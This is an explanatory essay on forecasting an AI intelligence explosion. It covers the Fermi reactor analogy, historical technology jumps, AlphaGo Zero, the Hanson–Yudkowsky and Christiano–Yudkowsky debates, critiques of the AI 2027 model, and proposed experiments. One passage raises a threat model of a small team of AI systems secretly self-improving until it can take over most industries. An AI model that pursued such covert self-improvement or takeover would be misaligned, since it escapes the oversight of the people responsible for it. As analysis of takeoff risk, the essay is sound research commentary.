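| 1 or more | It never levels off |

Raising k from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the final level tenfold, but raising it from 0.999 to just above 1 makes growth self-sustaining. By analogy, AI research could pass a similar point, where each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size.

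Yudkowsky describes how Enrico Fermi's team crossed this threshold at the University of Chicago on December 2, 1942. The team had stacked uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court. Adding uranium raised k because each neutron became more likely to hit a nucleus before escaping. Fermi had calculated that the pile would become self-sustaining between its 56th and 57th layers, so the team inserted rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, before finishing layer 57. They then withdrew one rod six inches at a time. After each step, the neutron count rose and leveled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod withdrawn another twelve inches and said the count would now keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

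k was 1.0006, so it took more than a thousand generations for the number of neutrons to double. Most neutrons appear almost immediately after a nucleus splits. If all of them did, the thousand generations would have taken about a tenth of a second. But about 0.6% appear later, when fragments of the nucleus break down. Without these late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946, too low for the reaction to grow, so its growth was limited by how quickly they appeared. If k had been little more than half a percent higher, the reaction could have grown without waiting for them.

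Ord's generation time plays the same role in AI. Yudkowsky's very fast takeoff scenario requires both a high gain and a short delay, so that AI can improve itself without waiting for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky also considers whether more hardware could trigger an intelligence explosion, much as more bricks made the reactor's chain reaction self-sustaining. Suppose an AI design can already improve itself a little, and someone then runs it with 100,000 times as much compute. The extra compute could make every improvement more valuable and push the self-improvement loop past its threshold. Yudkowsky sees this as a real possibility but has almost no way to estimate its probability. An increase this large would give companies much less warning if it happened all at once. At the usual rate of about fourfold a year, it would take about eight years, and companies would probably see progress speed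 up along the way.

Before they started, Fermi's team understood how neutrons and uranium behave. They could calculate the effect of one more layer, and they had the rods ready. They could also use the formula above to predict the threshold. As k approaches 1, the inverse of the neutron count falls in a straight line toward zero, so the team could work out from readings of an unfinished pile how many more layers it needed. If they had only extrapolated the neutron count, or just kept adding bricks, they could have been badly surprised.

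Fermi could predict which layer of bricks would take k past 1, but AI companies are much closer to adding bricks without knowing where the threshold is. Growth accelerates only if the returns to software research exceed 1, and Forethought's estimate of those returns ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, so it can't show whether AI has crossed the threshold. Research problems also usually get harder as people solve the easy ones, whereas uranium doesn't become noticeably harder to split as a short reaction grows. And AI researchers, human or artificial, would look for ways around an obstacle, while a pile of bricks can't push a cadmium rod back out. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to explain what a threshold is and explicitly rejects it as an argument that AI will undergo an intelligence explosion.

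### Jumps in other technologies

Steam engines and aircraft improved gradually, but some technologies improved suddenly. AI Impacts tried to find as many of these jumps as it could. It offered $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. It then measured each proposed jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

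Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports results for 37 trends. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five brought between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) also counts 53 events that were smaller or whose size depended more on how the researchers drew the trend.

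The large jumps had different causes. Some came from a new physical principle. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, carried messages as electrical signals instead of by ship, and nuclear weapons released energy by splitting atoms instead of through chemical reactions. Others came from a decision to build something unusually large. The steamship *Great Eastern*, also from 1858, was several times larger than any earlier ship because its designer wanted it to reach Australia without refueling. This jump in size involved no self-reinforcing growth. The ship lost money, and nobody built a larger one for about four decades.

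Both types of jump could happen in AI. A new learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects would be like the telegraph, especially if companies already had the chips to run it. A company could also train a model far larger than the trend predicts, just as the *Great Eastern* was far larger than the trend in ship sizes predicted. However, the scaling laws imply that each further increase in a model's size reduces prediction error by less, so a jump in size would bring a smaller jump in performance.

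Whether an invention appears as a sudden jump depends as much on the measure as on the invention. AI Impacts found at least seven jumps in the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic that each equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, including two that equaled more than a hundred. But penicillin, one of the most important drugs ever discovered, produced no jump of more than ten years in the trend of American deaths from syphilis. A laboratory breakthrough can take years to reach the people who need it, and other causes may already be moving the trend in the same direction.

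AI Impacts looked for trends that people already suspected of jumping, so the rate of jumps among all technologies must be lower than its ten large events among 37 trends would suggest. Some of those trends also cover centuries and contain several jumps, while a forecast about AI concerns a few years. For both reasons, the survey's results can't be read as a 27% chance of a jump in AI. They do show that technology sometimes jumps, and they give forecasters a reason to look for the conditions that allowed each jump, such as an untried physical principle or a buyer willing to pay for extreme size. Leading AI companies already compete hard on the main benchmarks, so a cheap way to make a large leap on one of them probably wouldn't go unused for long.

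### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Google DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. It began with random moves, played against itself, and adjusted its network to prefer moves that led to wins. After three days it beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). AlphaGo Zero used a single network to suggest moves and judge positions, tasks that the older design split between two networks.

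Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the 2008 debate with Hanson, who had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than a system's basic design, or "architecture". In his MIRI essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge. One laboratory had also pulled far ahead with a simple design, although Hanson had expected AI to need many specialized parts from many companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any person, without improving their own design. Yudkowsky thought this showed that something resembling an explosion doesn't require self-improvement. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress.

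Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was another simple, general tool, like the standard methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Those tools also outperform people, and he had never claimed that researchers had found them all. In his experience, most real problems require complex combinations of tools, and the hard part is getting the details right. He therefore considered one more good tool weak evidence that a single project could outperform the rest of the world at almost everything. He also noted that progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates.

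Hanson was right that success at Go didn't show how soon AI would master other work. But his estimate of centuries now looks far too long, and one general type of network has proved useful for a much wider range of tasks than his argument suggested. These networks learned from human writing, so their success doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim that accumulated human knowledge matters little.

AlphaGo Zero improved quickly because it could play games rapidly and get a reliable result from each one. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. The rules of Go determined the winner of each game, so training didn't depend on slow experiments or uncertain feedback. Mathematics and programming share some of this advantage because a computer can check many proofs and programs. AI research has less of it because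 testing a new model design can require a long training run.

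## How the forecasting methods are criticised

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from AlphaGo Zero partly because they disagree about how to forecast. Hanson trusts patterns that have held in many past cases, while Yudkowsky wants a model of what caused those patterns, because he expects AI to change the causes.

### Trends or mechanisms

Psychologists call Hanson's approach the *outside view*. For example, you can predict when you'll finish your Christmas shopping more accurately by asking when you finished last year than by planning each trip in detail. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which people who pictured the details (the *inside view*) became more optimistic and less accurate. In 2008 Hanson complained that most writing on a future singularity took the inside view. He predicted that people would defend it by explaining why their case was an exception.

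Hanson also distrusted new theoretical concepts, since anyone can invent them. He wanted people to show first that a concept was useful in familiar cases with plenty of data, because the distant future is "just the wrong place to try new things". In the debate that he and Yudkowsky later published, he offered one such case, in which an investor considers UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to keep improving its own tools in secret until it can take over most industries. Engelbart's laboratory, the closest real example, came nowhere near doing so. Hanson asked why anyone who would refuse to invest in UberTool should find the same plan believable for a small team of AI systems.

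In his reply, Yudkowsky borrows from the economist Robert Lucas, who in 1976 criticized how economists predicted the effects of government policy. They had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. But when the US Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, companies and workers began to expect the higher inflation, and the curve shifted.

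The *Lucas critique* is the general point that a trend can fail when the process behind it changes. Suppose, for example, that unemployment is 6% when inflation matches people's expectations, and falls by half a percentage point for every point of unexpected inflation. For years everyone expects 2% inflation, so economists see 6% unemployment in years with 2% inflation and 5% in years with 4% inflation. The government extends this trend and aims for 6% inflation, hoping for 4% unemployment. This works for a year. Then people expect 6% inflation and build it into wages and prices, so unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays high. The old data were accurate, but the trend held only as long as expectations didn't change.

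Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why his chart showed computers improving at the same pace even after they had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this treats the trend as the cause. He argues that chips improved at that pace because human engineers were designing them, and that faster engineers should produce faster progress. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds, so it would be odd if they still needed 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

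This is a good reason not to extend a trend past the point where AI takes over the research. But it doesn't provide a replacement forecast, which would depend on how quickly improvements get harder to find, and nobody can observe that directly. Yudkowsky argues that past progress limits how steeply the difficulty can be rising, because a rise steep enough to prevent an explosion should already have slowed human engineers down. But that follows only if their research effort stayed constant. If effort triples and efficiency doubles every year, progress looks steady even though the returns to research are only about 0.63, well below the explosion threshold of 1.

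Today's growth models partly satisfy both men. Jones developed his equation to explain ordinary economic growth, so it has a track record on familiar data. It also includes researchers as a cause of progress.

### Predictions that fit both views

If two theories of takeoff differ, they should imply different observations. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds and tried to find events they would predict differently. They had great difficulty finding any that would happen before the end of takeoff.

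Christiano expected AI to become steadily more useful in many industries, attract enormous investment and speed up research well before it could replace researchers. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption might keep AI's economic effects small until some system crossed a threshold and changed everything within days. He also said that larger effects along the way wouldn't contradict his view, so economic growth, the easiest thing to measure, was no longer a clear test of their disagreement.

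Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same problem with Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leaped ahead in two. They considered a bet on whether Codex's income would grow smoothly or in jumps, but didn't agree on how to measure "jumpy". Christiano objected that someone with such a broad forecast can't later claim that events proved him right. If a wide range of outcomes would have been unsurprising, none of them is much evidence for the theory.

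Yudkowsky defended his theory by saying that his confident predictions are about what happens after self-improvement passes a threshold. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which behaves very differently just below and just above its threshold. A theory of this type can be correct and still imply little about the years before the threshold, but then the events of those years can't do much to support it.

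Christiano did predict one intermediate stage, in which AI would make the whole field's research twice as fast. He thought the pace might double again six months later, and again three months after that. METR's estimate for Anthropic resembles the first doubling, but at one company. It is mild evidence for Christiano's view, since Yudkowsky thought AI might skip this stage, though he didn't rule it out.

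### The olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky could turn only one of their disagreements into a bet, which was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. They bet credibility instead of money, on terms given in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Christiano gave less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16%, that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal under its time limits in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano separately gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years.

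The probabilities determine how much credibility was at stake. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so if AI won gold, an observer who had trusted them equally should give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight. If AI failed, the ratio would be 92 to 84 in Christiano's favor, and Christiano's share of the weight would rise only from 50% to about 52%. Yudkowsky could gain much more than he could lose because neither of them thought a gold medal was likely.

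Christiano later posted detailed rules on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours, and only complete solutions counted. Its developers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems or report only the best of a hundred attempts.

In July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit. The contest's coordinators gave it 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. OpenAI's model reached the same level, though the company hadn't officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favor, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

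Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. An update of that size is right if gold is about 2.3 times as likely in a world heading for a hard takeoff as in one that is not. But he had also said the wager was a poor test of his main views, because he expected smooth progress where many companies compete for large profits, and few had invested in automated theorem proving. There was also hardly any past trend to extrapolate. Part of the gap between the two forecasts concerned the contest itself. Christiano had doubled his estimate from 4% to 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds, without learning anything new about AI.

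Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the medal mainly showed better reliability, because the five problems that AI solved were no harder than ones it could already solve. The sixth was one of only three problems since 2000 with the highest difficulty rating, so failing to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Yudkowsky won the wager fairly, but the result is weak evidence about whether AI's abilities improve in jumps.

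### When the choice of curve decides the date

A bet tests a forecast but not the calculations behind it. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, came with a simulation of when AI would become a superhuman programmer. A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model's roughly 300 lines of code and, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), objected to its structure as well as to individual errors.

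Part of the simulation extrapolated AI's time horizon. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, highlights that the forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve that reaches infinity within a few years, wherever it starts.

A simplified version shows why the starting point matters so little. The table shows how long it takes to reach a 20,000-hour horizon, or about ten years of full-time work, if the first doubling takes six months.

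| Time horizon at the start | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 13.1 years | 4.7 years |
| 1 minute | 10.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 1 hour | 7.1 years | 3.9 years |

If the length of tasks AI systems can handle doubles at a steady rate, a system that can handle only one-second tasks is almost six years behind one that can handle one-hour tasks. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the gap is less than ten months, and both systems' task lengths reach infinity after exactly five years. Today's measured abilities therefore have little effect on the forecast, which depends almost entirely on the length of the first doubling and the assumed 10% reduction.

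The curve doesn't show that AI will reach an infinite time horizon in five years rather than fifty, though such a horizon isn't absurd in itself. The critique also found that the curve the forecasters had shown the public differed from the one in their simulation. They had fitted another curve to results on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but didn't use it in the simulation.

The *AI 2027* team rejected most of the criticisms but acknowledged some outright errors. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they report that the corrections moved one median forecast from August 2027 to November 2029. They argue that the alternative to modeling is "vibes", and that a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They compare their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people for a war without predicting its course. *Analyzing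 a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but says that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

The team's defense is a good argument for publishing the model, since nobody could have found the errors in an unpublished intuition, but a weaker one for trusting its dates. The 40% was a judgment, and running thousands of simulations doesn't change that. An accurate forecast wouldn't validate the method either. The AI Futures Project's November forecast of 2027 is close to the uncorrected model's date, but it is based mainly on newer evidence from outside the model.

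### Fitting a model to steady growth

Models based on Jones's equation don't assume that progress will accelerate. But their estimates of the returns to research come from a period of fairly steady growth, so those estimates may be unreliable once progress speeds up.

Ho and Whitfill raise this problem about their own estimates. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Forecasters now apply it to a research workforce that might grow a thousandfold within a few years. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

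Data from a period of steady growth may not show how much progress would speed up if research effort suddenly jumped. Suppose research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both doubled every year. Jones's equation fits this perfectly whether λ and β are both 0.6 or both 0.2. The returns are 1 in either case, and no amount of data from the steady period could distinguish the two. But if AI then suddenly multiplied research effort by 1,000, progress would immediately become about 63 times as fast (1,000^0.6) in the first case and only about four times as fast (1,000^0.2) in the second.

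Bottlenecks are also hard to detect in past data. If labor and compute have always doubled together, total research effort has doubled too, whether or not one can replace the other. Researchers can learn how far labor substitutes for compute only when one grows faster than the other, as would happen if AI automated research while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

Taken literally, the equation also implies that a company with enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill point out that experiments take time and that some discoveries have to come before others. Economists can add a limit on how much work researchers can usefully do at once, but this limit makes the model harder to estimate.

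The acceleration of 2026 could help narrow the forecasts because it departs from steady growth. Suppose AI has tripled Anthropic's software progress while compute for experiments stayed the same. If researchers became four times as productive, as the company's engineers reported, software progress rises with productivity to the power of 0.79. If they became 12 times as productive, as informal reports suggest, the exponent is only 0.44. A further tenfold gain in productivity would then make progress either 6.2 or 2.8 times as fast. A reliable measurement of how much AI helps researchers would therefore narrow the forecasts more than another decade of data from steady growth. Ord's result implies, however, that the measurement would describe only the levels of capability that AI had already reached.

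### Whether anyone could prove the hypothesis wrong

Some critics think the intelligence explosion hypothesis has had long enough to produce evidence. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) describes the record since Good's paper as "Sixty Years Without Empirical Validation". El Louadi argues that self-improvement experiments made modest gains for one or two rounds and then leveled off, and that people designed every major AI advance from 2023 to 2025. The paper, dated November 30, 2025, also says that progress had shown "no inflection point".

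In the chart offered in support of that last claim, El Louadi calculated the line for "observed" loss by applying a scaling law to the growth in training compute, rather than by measuring models. If an AI system had discovered a far better training method in 2024, the real loss would have dropped, but the line would have looked the same.

A second chart compares rising research spending with shrinking gains on MMLU, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores on this exam can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. Going from 44% to 60.1% removes about 29% of a model's mistakes, and going from 88% to 91.6% removes 30%.

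The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall about seven times as fast around February 2026, less than three months after the date on El Louadi's paper. The paper's claim that there was no inflection point is therefore out of date, at least for OpenAI. The stricter claim, that no AI system has kept improving itself without people, has held up better. AI agents probably didn't start the faster fall in OpenAI's loss, and Anthropic's chart of its research still showed 0% of the work at the highest level of automation.

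Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is also weaker evidence against one than it seems. For nearly all of that time, no machine could design better machines, so both believers and skeptics would have predicted no explosion. This history counts against people who expected such machines early, but it is little help in predicting what will happen now that AI can do part of the research.

El Louadi's complaint is valid against anyone who keeps moving the threshold. Believers can dismiss any disappointing result by saying that AI isn't capable enough yet, and skeptics can dismiss any acceleration by saying that people were still involved. To avoid this, each side would have to say in advance what evidence would count against its view.

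| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Better software alone can sustain an acceleration | AI does nearly all of a company's research with fixed compute, and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last |
| The feedback is much too weak to sustain itself | Under the same conditions, each doubling takes less time than the last |
| AI will improve without a sudden jump | One system far outperforms every earlier one at tasks on which many companies were already competing |
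| A sudden jump separates today's AI from superhuman AI | AI overtakes the best human researchers through a series of models, each somewhat better than the last |

None of these would be conclusive. For example, a loop could stall for a year and then recover, or accelerate for a year and then run out of improvements. But the first two claims predict opposite results from the same situation. Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find such a disagreement in 2021 and did not succeed.

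### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing records, and that experiments would now be more useful. One proposal is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves its algorithms. Randomising matters because a company would normally give more compute to its most promising projects, whose teams might make more progress even if the extra compute didn't help.

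Such a trial could help decide between the two estimates of compute's weight in research, which lead to opposite conclusions about the feedback loop. A team with a tenth of the usual compute should progress about 78% more slowly if the weight is two-thirds, but only about 37% more slowly if it is 0.2.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much of the progress attributed to software really came from better data. A laboratory could train old and new algorithms on both old and new data to measure each effect separately. They say that if data accounted for most of the gains, a software-only explosion might be less likely. That would depend on what made the data better, because AI can easily filter text or write practice problems, but it can't so easily speed up the collection of results from hospitals or factories.

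Further experiments would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A huge number of AI researchers could make progress using small training runs if the methods usually work at both scales, but would have to wait for the same few large machines if they often don't.

Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to resolve the dispute. Only a handful of companies can afford to test methods at the largest scale, and the effects of a moderate cut in compute may not predict those of an extreme one. A trial could give some teams a thousandth of the usual compute, but those teams might only be able to train models too small to show which methods work at full size.
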